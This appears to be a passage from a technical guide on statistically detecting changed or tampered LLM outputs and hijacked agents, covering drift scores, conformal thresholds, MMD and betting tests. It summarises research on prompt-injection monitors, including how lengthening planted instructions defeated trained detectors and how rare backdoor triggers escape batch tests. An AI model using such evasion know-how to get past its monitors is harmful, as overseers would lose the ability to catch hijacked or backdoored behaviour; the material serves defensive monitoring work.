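The drift score is −log f(x), so outputs in empty regions score high. The bandwidth h sets how quickly each stored output's contribution shrinks with distance. In the example with two kinds of output, h = 0.3 correctly gives normal outputs a higher density (0.5) than the abnormal one (0.04). With h = 2, the abnormal output gets the higher density, 0.93 against 0.89, because the estimate blurs the two clusters into one and repeats the error of the simple average. If h is too small, almost every new output looks abnormal. To choose h, the developer can leave out each stored output in turn and pick the value that gives the omitted outputs the highest probability.

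Density estimation can rank texts well, even though in theory the data needed for an accurate estimate grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared ten scoring methods on 12 collections of news, reviews, messages, emails and abstracts, with between 3,000 and about 29,000 normal texts for training. With the best embedding for each collection, the average AUROC was 0.907 for distance to the third nearest neighbour, 0.893 for a density estimate and 0.882 for the local outlier factor. Neural networks trained for the task did no better than these simple methods.

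Those figures are optimistic because Xiao and Fan could identify the best of 33 embeddings only from the test results. Averaged over all 33, the nearest-neighbour score drops to 0.777 and the density estimate to 0.734, while the local outlier factor moves into first place among the three at 0.783. The choice of embedding therefore matters more than the choice of score.

A score computed from embeddings cannot recover a difference that the embeddings barely capture. When Xiao and Fan treated positive film reviews as normal and negative ones as abnormal, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.568 on full reviews. On single sentences from reviews, two small language models that rated the texts directly reached 0.82 and 0.81, while nearest-neighbour scores based on embeddings from the same model families reached 0.54 and 0.48. Across all 12 collections, however, the embedding scores averaged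 0.79 and 0.77, and the direct ratings averaged 0.56 and 0.55. A language model that rates each output could therefore complement a drift score but not replace it.

Whether Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance works better also depends on the abnormal data. In one of Sun and colleagues' image tests, where both detectors accepted 95 per cent of normal images, the nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted an average of 29 per cent of abnormal images and the Mahalanobis detector 38 per cent. Yet Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sets of abnormal images, and its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two. For the summariser, nearest-neighbour distance is a sensible first choice because it can handle several kinds of output and needs no covariance matrix.

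### Setting the threshold from normal outputs

A developer rarely has examples of the attack to be detected, so the threshold has to come from normal outputs. The false alarm rate is the share of normal outputs that the detector flags. Estimating this rate from the same outputs used to build the baseline is misleading. For instance, a stored output's nearest stored neighbour is itself, at distance 0. The developer should therefore split the trusted outputs into a reference set, which supplies the average or the stored neighbours, and a calibration set, used only to set the threshold.

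Some detectors sound an alarm when an output's score is a fixed number of standard deviations above the average score of normal outputs. If scores followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag 0.13 per cent of normal outputs. But distance scores cannot fall below 0 and often have a long upper tail. For a distribution of unknown shape, the rate could be as high as 10 per cent.

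It is safer to set the threshold by counting how many normal outputs would trigger the alarm. Sun and colleagues typically set it so that 95 per cent of normal data pass, and Darrin and colleagues so that at least 80 per cent do. Both choices would cause too many false alarms for a busy tool. At 1,000 summaries a day, the first would cause about 50 false alarms a day and the second up to 200.

The conformal rule makes the counting exact. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study its use for finding outliers. With n calibration scores s₁, …, sₙ, and higher scores meaning more abnormal, a new output with score s gets the p-value

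p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The detector sounds an alarm if p is at most α, the false alarm rate that the developer will accept. With n calibration outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the alarm can never sound at a rate of 1 per cent with fewer than 99 calibration outputs, or at 0.1 per cent with fewer than 999. With 99 outputs and a rate of 1 per cent, it sounds only when the new output scores higher than all of them. If the new output is normal, each of the 100 outputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so this happens one time in 100. Ties can only lower the false alarm rate.

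The argument works for any drift score, good or bad, as long as the calibration outputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design that uses the same rule, states this condition. Independent outputs of an unchanged tool, for an unchanged mix of requests, are exchangeable. The condition fails if the department starts to send leases, if the provider updates the model, or if the calibration set covers a quiet month and the new output comes from a busy one. It also fails if the developer adjusts the score after seeing the calibration outputs. A developer who sets a separate threshold for each type of request needs 99 or 999 calibration outputs for each type.

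Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues show that the rate varies between sets according to a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 99 calibration outputs and a target of 1 per cent, the real rate has a 13.5 per cent chance (0.98⁹⁹) of exceeding 2 per cent and about a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 3 per cent. With 999 outputs, the chance of exceeding 2 per cent falls below 1 per cent.

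A developer who wants more certainty can use more calibration data. If the alarm sounds only above the highest of 299 calibration scores, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is below 1 per cent, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Bates and colleagues also derive corrected p-values that give this kind of assurance at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration outputs and 90 per cent confidence, one of their corrections raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

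### Thresholds tuned on the test data

Some researchers instead choose the threshold that gives the best results on the same outputs they use to report performance. For example, Zanbaghi and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score and do not mention using separate data to tune it. The F1 score combines recall, the share of abnormal outputs that the detector flags, with precision, the share of flagged outputs that are abnormal.

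Tuning of this kind makes any detector look more accurate than it is. Suppose a detector assigns scores at random to 20 normal and 20 abnormal outputs. Its accuracy would average 50 per cent with a threshold fixed in advance, but about 59 per cent with the best threshold for those 40 outputs. Avoiding false alarms in a test is even easier, since a threshold just above the highest normal score produces none. By the conformal argument, a threshold set this way on 20 normal outputs has an expected false alarm rate of 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent, on new normal outputs.

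### Reading a reported accuracy

A small test can look perfect by luck, even with a threshold fixed in advance. If the true false alarm rate is r, the probability of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 20 trials, this falls to 5 per cent when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

If a detector raises no false alarms on 20 normal outputs, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its true false-alarm rate is 13.9 per cent. For larger tests with no false alarms, this bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of normal outputs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a developer needs 2,995 normal outputs without a false alarm. Recall is just as uncertain in small tests. If a detector catches 17 of 20 abnormal outputs, its measured recall is 85 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 per cent. These calculations assume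 independent trials, and several answers to the same prompt provide less information than the same number of answers to different prompts.

The mix of normal and abnormal outputs also matters. Many tests contain about as many abnormal outputs as normal ones, while in real use a trigger may fire once in 10,000 outputs. Suppose that a detector has a recall of 85 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and that the tool returns a million outputs:

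- 100 outputs are triggered, and the detector catches 85 of them.
- 999,900 outputs are normal, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real, yet the detector's accuracy, the share of all outputs it classifies correctly, is 99.0 per cent. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

If π is the share of abnormal outputs, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

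With a recall of 85 per cent, the formula gives these values:

| Abnormal outputs | Precision at a 1% false alarm rate | Precision at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 46.2% | 89.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.8% | 46.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7.8% |

If 1 in 10,000 outputs has shifted in meaning, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0085 per cent, with no loss of recall, for half the alarms to be real. Setting a threshold for that rate with the conformal rule would take nearly 12,000 calibration outputs.

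The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed to limit the share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values of m outputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the outputs with the k smallest p-values. Here q is the share of false alarms that the developer will tolerate. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds with conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. But the procedure can still require a lot of calibration data. To flag a single triggered output among 10,000 with q = 10 per cent, it needs a p-value of at most 0.00001, and therefore at least 99,999 calibration outputs.

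A second check on every flagged output is often more practical. If it also has a recall of 85 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 72 real alarms and 100 false ones remain from the million outputs. But the errors will overlap, because an unusual but harmless summary is likely to set off both. A different kind of check, such as comparing the notice period in the summary with the contract, is therefore better than a second embedding.

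### How evaluations of agent monitors treat rare attacks and unseen tools

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured how much such problems matter for a related kind of detector, which looks for signs that an agent has obeyed instructions an attacker planted in a tool's output. This detector examines the agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its tool calls and the replies, rather than the meaning of a tool's text.

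The researchers first audited eleven earlier evaluations, including the one in *TraceAegis*. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the samples in test sets that also included normal ones. No evaluation varied that share, and six reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source. Only one considered attackers who adapt to the detector.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic trajectories. Three of the detectors use different amounts of information about the tools. The simplest, a behavioural model, uses features such as the number of calls and the length of the replies. A combined model adds the number of calls to each tool, and a sequence model, a small neural network, processes the tools in order. The thresholds came from the training data, where they flagged 80 per cent of the attacks.

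Despite an AUROC of 0.879, the combined model had a precision of only 7.6 per cent at an attack rate of 2 per cent, or 12.2 false alarms for every true alarm. The formula above gives the same precision from the model's recall of 77.1 per cent and false alarm rate of 19.2 per cent. The sequence model reached a precision of 23.8 per cent.

Precision also depended on which harmless trajectories the test contained. The combined model flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless trajectories but 38.7 per cent of "hard negatives", harmless ones that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same attack rate, its precision was 11.7 per cent when all the harmless trajectories were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when they were all hard negatives. Similarly, a precision figure for the summariser would tell readers little unless they knew how many unusual but legitimate contracts the test included.

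One detector, which weighs word frequencies in the trajectory's full text, raised no false alarms on 825 harmless trajectories. Abbasi and colleagues take this to mean that its false alarm rate is at most 0.4 per cent, and so its precision is at least 77 per cent at a 2 per cent attack rate. With the same bound, precision could be as low as 2 per cent at an attack rate of one in 10,000.

To study unseen tools, the researchers hid the names of a growing share of the tools from the trained detectors:

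| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarm rate, all known | False alarm rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the detectors reversed completely, and knowing the tools no longer gave an advantage by the time about half of them were new. The main cause was that the sequence model had never been trained on the single special token it uses for every unknown tool, because its training data contained no unknown tools. When the researchers replaced 20 per cent of the tools with this token during training, the AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794, and the false alarm rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout.

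Thresholds also failed for a detector without this flaw. It turns each step into an embedding, so it can represent tool names it has not seen before. Its false alarm rate was 0.1 per cent on the standard test. When the researchers withheld a whole domain from training, such as coding or banking, the rate rose to between 4.6 and 10.6 per cent in three of five domains, and recall dropped to 34.5 and 62.0 per cent in the other two. This is the closest parallel to a drift detector for text, whose threshold may fail in the same way when a new type of contract arrives.

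Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled trajectories from the new domain helped only partly. The combined model's false alarm rate fell to between 22 and 31 per cent, which is still too high, and the sequence model detected only 12 to 27 per cent of attacks at a 2 per cent attack rate.

The models had also learned to rely on reply length, which the attacker controls. Attacked trajectories in AgentDrift tend to contain shorter replies. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the combined model's recall fell from 77.1 to 3.3 per cent and the sequence model's from 68.2 per cent to zero. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still have fooled the agent.

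Detectors trained on AgentDrift all performed at about chance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, with AUROCs from 0.473 to 0.520. The same kinds of detector reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. Much of that success came from superficial differences in wording. Five fixed attack strings occurred in 99.6 per cent of AgentDojo's successful attacks and in none of its harmless runs, so a rule that searched for them had an AUROC of 0.998.

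AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, did carry over. It needed no training on either benchmark and reached 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At a 2 per cent attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo was 9.6 per cent with Llama and 32.0 per cent with Claude, but on AgentDrift its precision with Claude was only 5.4 per cent. Its developer, Meta, had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the results on that benchmark may be optimistic.

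Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they used one pair of benchmarks, only 392 harmless AgentDojo runs and no adaptive attackers. Except for the AlignmentCheck tests, most of their analyses were repeats whose approximate results they already knew. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but precision depends mathematically on the attack rate for every detector. They recommend reporting precision at stated attack rates, describing the harmless cases, setting thresholds without using test data, and including a test with many new tools. For a text detector, the equivalent of this last test is to remove one type of request from the baseline and calibration data and measure how many of the normal outputs for that type set off the alarm.

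## Testing whether a batch of outputs has changed

The developer can detect a change too slight to show in any single summary by comparing a batch of new outputs with a batch of baseline outputs. A two-sample test measures the distance between the batches and gives a p-value, the probability of a distance at least that large if both came from the same distribution.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

If the tool has not changed, a new summary should resemble an old one about as much as two old ones resemble each other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns this idea into a number. It requires a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two outputs. Suppose that the kernel is cosine similarity and that φ(x) is the embedding of x, scaled to length 1, so that k(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y). If μ_P and μ_Q are the average embeddings of old and new outputs, the squared distance between them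 is

|μ_P − μ_Q|² = μ_P · μ_P + μ_Q · μ_Q − 2 μ_P · μ_Q

The product of two averages equals the average product of two independent draws, so the same distance can be written in terms of similarities alone:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent old outputs, y and y′ are independent new ones, and E stands for the average. The formula adds the average similarities within the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them.

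To estimate MMD² from m old and n new outputs, the developer averages over pairs of different outputs:

estimate = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2 / mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The estimate excludes each output's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would make the estimate too large on average. This exclusion makes the estimate unbiased, but it can then fall slightly below 0 even though the true value can't. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses this estimator for batches of equal size to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises.

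The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. With cosine similarity, MMD compares only the average embeddings. Suppose half the old outputs have the embedding (1, 0) and half (−1, 0), and the new ones are split evenly between (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so MMD is 0 although every output has changed. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − y|² / 2h²), detects this change. With h = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within each set and 0.37 between them, which gives an MMD² of 0.40. Given enough data, a Gaussian kernel will detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings.

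### A permutation test on eight summaries

Suppose the developer has four old and four new summaries of the same contract. Any two summaries from the same batch have a similarity of 0.9, and each old summary has a similarity of 0.6 to each new one. The estimate is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6.

To judge whether 0.6 is large, the developer pools the eight summaries, divides them into two groups of four in every possible way, and computes the estimate for each division. If the tool has not changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real division should look like any other. There are 70 divisions:

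| Old summaries in the two groups | Number of divisions | Estimate of MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 and 1 | 32 | 0.075 |
| 2 and 2 | 36 | −0.1 |

Only the real division and the same division with the batches swapped reach 0.6, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9 per cent. With three summaries in each batch, there would be only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value would be 2/20, or 10 per cent.

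Larger batches have too many divisions to list, so the developer tries B random ones and computes

p = (1 + number of random divisions with an estimate at least as large) / (1 + B)

With 999 divisions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The random divisions add little computation because they reuse the same pairwise similarities and need no new calls to the tool. Chauvin and colleagues omit both 1s from the formula in their log-probability test, which allows a p-value of exactly 0, though a finite number of divisions can't justify that certainty.

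As with the conformal rule, the outputs must be exchangeable when the tool is unchanged, so with fixed probes the developer can shuffle outputs only within each probe. Gao and colleagues' kernel also compares only answers to the same prompt.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) apply a permutation test to embeddings. They compare two whole distributions of cosine similarities rather than using MMD. One distribution covers pairs of old outputs, and the other covers pairs of an old and a new output. They shuffle the outputs rather than the similarities, because similarities that share an output are correlated.

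The researchers asked nine models a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and four others, such as comedian or child, to alter them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the test found a significant change at the 5 per cent level in none of the eight medical cases and five of the eight others. Across all nine models, it flagged 7 of 36 medical cases and 11 of 36 others, when chance would account for about two in each group. The researchers attribute the extra medical cases to smaller models, whose answers shift when irrelevant instructions change. But nobody checked the answers independently, so we can't tell which results were real shifts and which were errors of the test.

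A significant result indicates that the outputs differ in meaning as the embedding model represents it. Rauba and colleagues point out that a non-significant result does not show that the distributions are identical. They also found that p-values depend on the choice of embedding model. Drift scores for single outputs depend on it too.

### Wasserstein distance and trained classifiers

Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance by which one set of outputs must move to become the other. For two batches of equal size, it can be computed by pairing each old output with a new one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Suppose the distances are:

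| | New output A | New output B |
|---|---|---|
| Old output 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Old output 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Pairing 1 with A and 2 with B gives an average distance of 0.2, and the other pairing gives 0.35. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, 0.2. It has the same unit as the pairwise distances, so it is easier to interpret than MMD.

Wasserstein distance is noisy in high dimensions. Two batches from an unchanged tool still differ by chance, and in d dimensions the Wasserstein distance between them can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where n is the batch size. At that rate, with 384 dimensions, increasing the batches from 100 to 10,000 outputs would reduce this spurious distance by about 1 per cent, while MMD (the square root of MMD²) would shrink to a tenth. Text embeddings vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the Wasserstein distance shrinks faster in practice, and a permutation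 test controls false alarms in either case. Wasserstein distance works best on a single number per output, such as a sentiment score, which avoids the slow convergence.

A developer can also train a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones and test it on outputs held out from training. If the tool is unchanged, the classifier can only guess. On 100 held-out outputs, half of them old, it would get 59 or more right by chance only 4.4 per cent of the time, so 59 correct answers would be evidence of a change. The classifier can find a relevant difference that a fixed kernel gives little weight, and the developer can read the new outputs it classifies most confidently to see what changed. But training uses part of the data, and the classifier may rely on something trivial, such as a new date format. For a small batch of probe answers, MMD with a permutation test is simpler.

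### A rare trigger in a large batch

All these methods work best when most outputs change. Suppose that a share ε of the new outputs comes from a different distribution R, for example because a trigger has fired, and the rest still come from the old distribution P. The new average embedding is

μ_new = (1 − ε) μ_P + ε μ_R

and therefore

|μ_new − μ_P|² = ε² |μ_R − μ_P|²

The same derivation holds for any kernel, with the kernel's own features in place of the embedding. If the trigger fires on 1 per cent of requests, squared MMD falls to one ten-thousandth of its full value. In the example with eight summaries, it would fall from 0.6 to 0.00006.

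When nothing has changed, the random error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a batch of n outputs. Detecting misbehaviour in a fraction ε of outputs therefore requires a batch about 1/ε² times as large as detecting it in all of them. If 20 outputs on each side are enough to detect a tool that always misbehaves, detecting the same misbehaviour at a rate of 1 per cent with equal reliability takes about 200,000 on each side.

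Using another distance does not remove the problem. Wasserstein distance shrinks in proportion to ε, just as MMD does before it is squared. Even the best possible classifier, trained on equal numbers of old and new outputs, would be right only 50.5 per cent of the time, because 99 per cent of the new outputs are indistinguishable from old ones. The developer would need about 27,000 held-out outputs for a test at the 5 per cent significance level to have even a 50 per cent chance of distinguishing that accuracy from guessing.

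An experiment on model outputs shows the same dilution. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) mixed texts from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They measured each text's perplexity under GPT-2 and compared sets of 22,000 texts with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test compares the share of each set that falls below every perplexity value and reports the largest gap. When each set came entirely from a different model, the gap was 0.365. When 1 per cent of a set came from the other model, the gap between it and the unmixed set was 0.003 or 0.004, and the test detected no difference. It did detect a difference between sets whose mixtures differed by 4 or 5 percentage points, where the gaps were 0.015 to 0.020.

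These gaps are almost exactly 0.365 times the difference in the mixture, which is closer than independent samples would normally allow. The researchers had 22,000 texts from each model, so a pure set and its 1 per cent mixture must have shared about 99 per cent of their texts. If the two sets had no texts in common, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.008, twice the effect of the 1 per cent mixture. A true gap that small would reach significance only with about 280,000 texts per set. The overlap also makes the p-values for the larger differences unreliable.

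A rare trigger is easier to detect if the developer counts extreme outputs instead of averaging over all of them. For example, if a drift score has a recall of 85 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for single outputs, a batch of 1,000 normal outputs produces one alarm on average and five or more only 0.4 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of the outputs are triggered, the batch produces 9.5 alarms on average and five or more about 96 per cent of the time. Counting works only if each triggered output stands out on its own. Neither method would detect a trigger that slightly changes the tone of 1 per cent of summaries.

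### Persistent homology

Yang, in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, tested a method that compares the shapes of two sets of embeddings. Persistent homology tracks how points join into clusters as the distance at which they count as connected increases. On a line, the points 0, 3 and 6 join at distances 3 and 3, while 1, 2 and 6 join at 1 and 4. Comparing averages would not separate these sets, since both average 3, but comparing their lists of joining distances would. Yang measured the Wasserstein distance between such lists.

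Yang constructed three kinds of drift that limit the advantage of conventional methods and compared eight topological features with six conventional ones, using two datasets and two embedding models. When the arrangement of the points changed but their average stayed exactly the same, the joining distances had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for the best conventional method, MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Conventional methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and no method did more than moderately well on changes of style.

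The data represented text sent to models, not tool outputs, and the kind of drift on which persistent homology did better was artificial. An attacker who tampers with a tool has no reason to keep its average embedding constant unless they know that a monitor checks it. If every embedding moves by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between embeddings stay the same, and so do the joining distances. Persistent homology then misses the change, which is the easiest kind for MMD to detect. It is therefore better as an addition to MMD than as a replacement, and at 37 to 45 milliseconds per window of data, it is fast enough to run alongside it.

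### Why daily tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time the developer runs it on an unchanged tool. Over m independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵐ

which is 79 per cent after 30 daily tests. The tests need not be independent for the problem to arise. If a developer adds each new output to the same growing batch, repeats an ordinary test every time and stops at the first significant result, a false alarm will eventually occur with near certainty.

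The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5 per cent, each daily test must use a level of 0.05/365, or 0.014 per cent. A permutation test then needs at least 7,299 random divisions, because fewer can't produce a p-value that small. A corrected test that detects a real change 80 per cent of the time needs only about 2.8 times as many tool outputs as an uncorrected one, according to an approximation given by Rauba and colleagues. But the developer has to choose the number of tests in advance, and a monitor may have to run indefinitely.

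### A test based on betting

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adapted a test that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The test simulates a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has changed.

For each new prompt, the baseline model and the current model each write an answer, and a scoring function rates both between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Call the scores b and b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The gambler's wealth then becomes

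W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where ε is the size of change that the developer is willing to tolerate. Suppose first that ε is 0, so the divisor is 1. If the model has not changed, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, and the factor averages exactly 1. The bet is fair, and no strategy can make it profitable on average. The test reports a change when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5 per cent. If an unchanged model had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who stopped there would have an average wealth above 1, which fair bets can't produce. The developer can therefore check after every prompt and continue for as long as necessary.

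If the model has changed, the network can learn to bet successfully. Suppose that its bets multiply wealth by 1.2 when they win and 0.8 when they lose, and that they win 60 per cent of the time. The logarithm of wealth then grows by an average of

0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 = 0.020

per prompt, so wealth reaches 20 after about 150 prompts. Larger bets would not necessarily be faster. With factors of 1.3 and 0.7, it would take about 200 prompts, because the losses hurt more. For this reason, the researchers train the network to maximise the average logarithm and not the average gain.

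The test allows a tolerance, ε, because a strict test would eventually detect even a trivial change. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest difference in the average of φ that any permitted network could produce. Wasserstein distance and MMD are defined the same way, but with other sets of functions in place of the networks. If the network-based distance is at most ε, the factor averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the guarantee against false alarms still holds. The test will eventually detect any larger change, provided the network learns well enough.

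To test the method on toxicity, the researchers trained three open models on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80 per cent of runs. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. In 24 runs on each unchanged model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. The assurance that false alarms are rare comes from the method's mathematics rather than from these runs, since even 24 runs without a false alarm would only put the true rate below 11.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

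In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 further on five sets of unrelated tasks, which made it more toxic. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. With 4,000 prompts, the test detected the change in all five versions in every run. It detected changes less often as they raised the tolerance towards the true distance. At two tolerances above the estimated distance for one version, the test still raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs. The researchers put the probability of this result at no more than 8.6 per cent, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms at a 5 per cent rate. The probability of three or more is 11.6 per cent, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

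The translation experiment compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a model trained for many languages. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. They set the tolerance to about 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and with one that included worked examples. The examples raised Llama 3's average score from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya scored 0.297. The test detected the difference between the two models after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs.

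For the summariser, the score could be its drift score or a rating of how cautious each summary is. The test misses any change that leaves the distribution of that score the same. It also needs a fresh pair of answers for each prompt. A customer who has lost access to the old version must use stored answers, and the test stops when those run out.

Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. In the dilution formula, φ lies between −½ and ½, so a trigger that fires on a share π of prompts can produce a distance of at most π. With a tolerance of 0.0038, a trigger that fires on fewer than 0.38 per cent of prompts counts as no change, however harmful the triggered answers are.

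### Tests for a changed model behind an API

Researchers have built other tests for customers who reach a model only through an API, the interface programs use to send it requests. Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token, so it measures wording and not meaning. Counting words instead of tokens, "the contract runs for two years" and "the contract never runs for two years" match in only two positions, because the extra word shifts the rest. "On 60 days' notice" and "on 6 days' notice" match in all but one.

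They asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each. The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of the models with a median power of 77.4 per cent, where power is the share of real changes detected. It did much worse when the only change was a moderate reduction in numerical precision. Its power was 100 per cent when the replacement model came from another family. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One service was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

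A large distance did not necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained about 39 per cent of the variation in differences in accuracy. Sometimes two versions were far apart even though both were nearly always wrong, because they were wrong in different ways.

Dima and colleagues used text features that are easier to interpret, including length, sentiment and the share of long words. They had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. Perplexity distinguished all four pairs of models they compared at 22,000 texts each, and produced no false alarms when they split each model's texts in half. Word count, sentiment and the share of long words also separated the models well, but a readability score sometimes failed to. Testing many features requires a Bonferroni correction, just as testing on many days does.

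Only some of these features concern meaning. To study subtle attacks, Dima and colleagues generated three sets of 3,000 book reviews and compared their sentiment scores. One set used an ordinary prompt, another added a line describing the model as sad, and the third added a line describing it as happy. A single gloomy review is normal, so an attack that makes reviews gloomier can only be detected by comparing distributions of scores.

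The log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues uses more information from each request. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens as well as the sampled token. The researchers send the letter "x", request one token, and average each candidate token's log-probability over several requests. To compare two periods, they take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average those differences across tokens. They use a permutation test to calculate the p-value.

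To compare methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some by further training and others by deleting weights or adding random noise. The log-probability test had an average AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Many of the alterations were tiny, which explains the large drop from the earlier results. The log-probability test detected a single step of ordinary further training, but training that adjusts fewer parameters was hard for every method to detect. Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions gave an AUROC of 0.878, with a confidence interval that overlaps widely with the log-probability test's, so the log-probability test's clearer advantage is cost. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, $146 with Gao and colleagues' test and $332 with the algebra questions. But only 23 per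 cent of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

B3IT, the method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the returned text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by Δ, the favoured one has a probability of

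1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

relative to the other, where T is the temperature. With a perfect tie, it is 0.5. If an update moves the scores apart by 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 becomes 0.5025, which is hard to distinguish from 0.5. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 0.99995, and one of the two tokens practically disappears.

The researchers find border inputs, where the most likely tokens are tied, by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce different answers. Such ties occur in practice because of rounding and variation in serving hardware. For each of five border inputs, they record 50 answers as a baseline and later collect three new ones. A single input would cause too many false alarms, because if two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all be the same 25 per cent of the time by chance. This happens for all five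 inputs at once in only about one in 1,000 tests.

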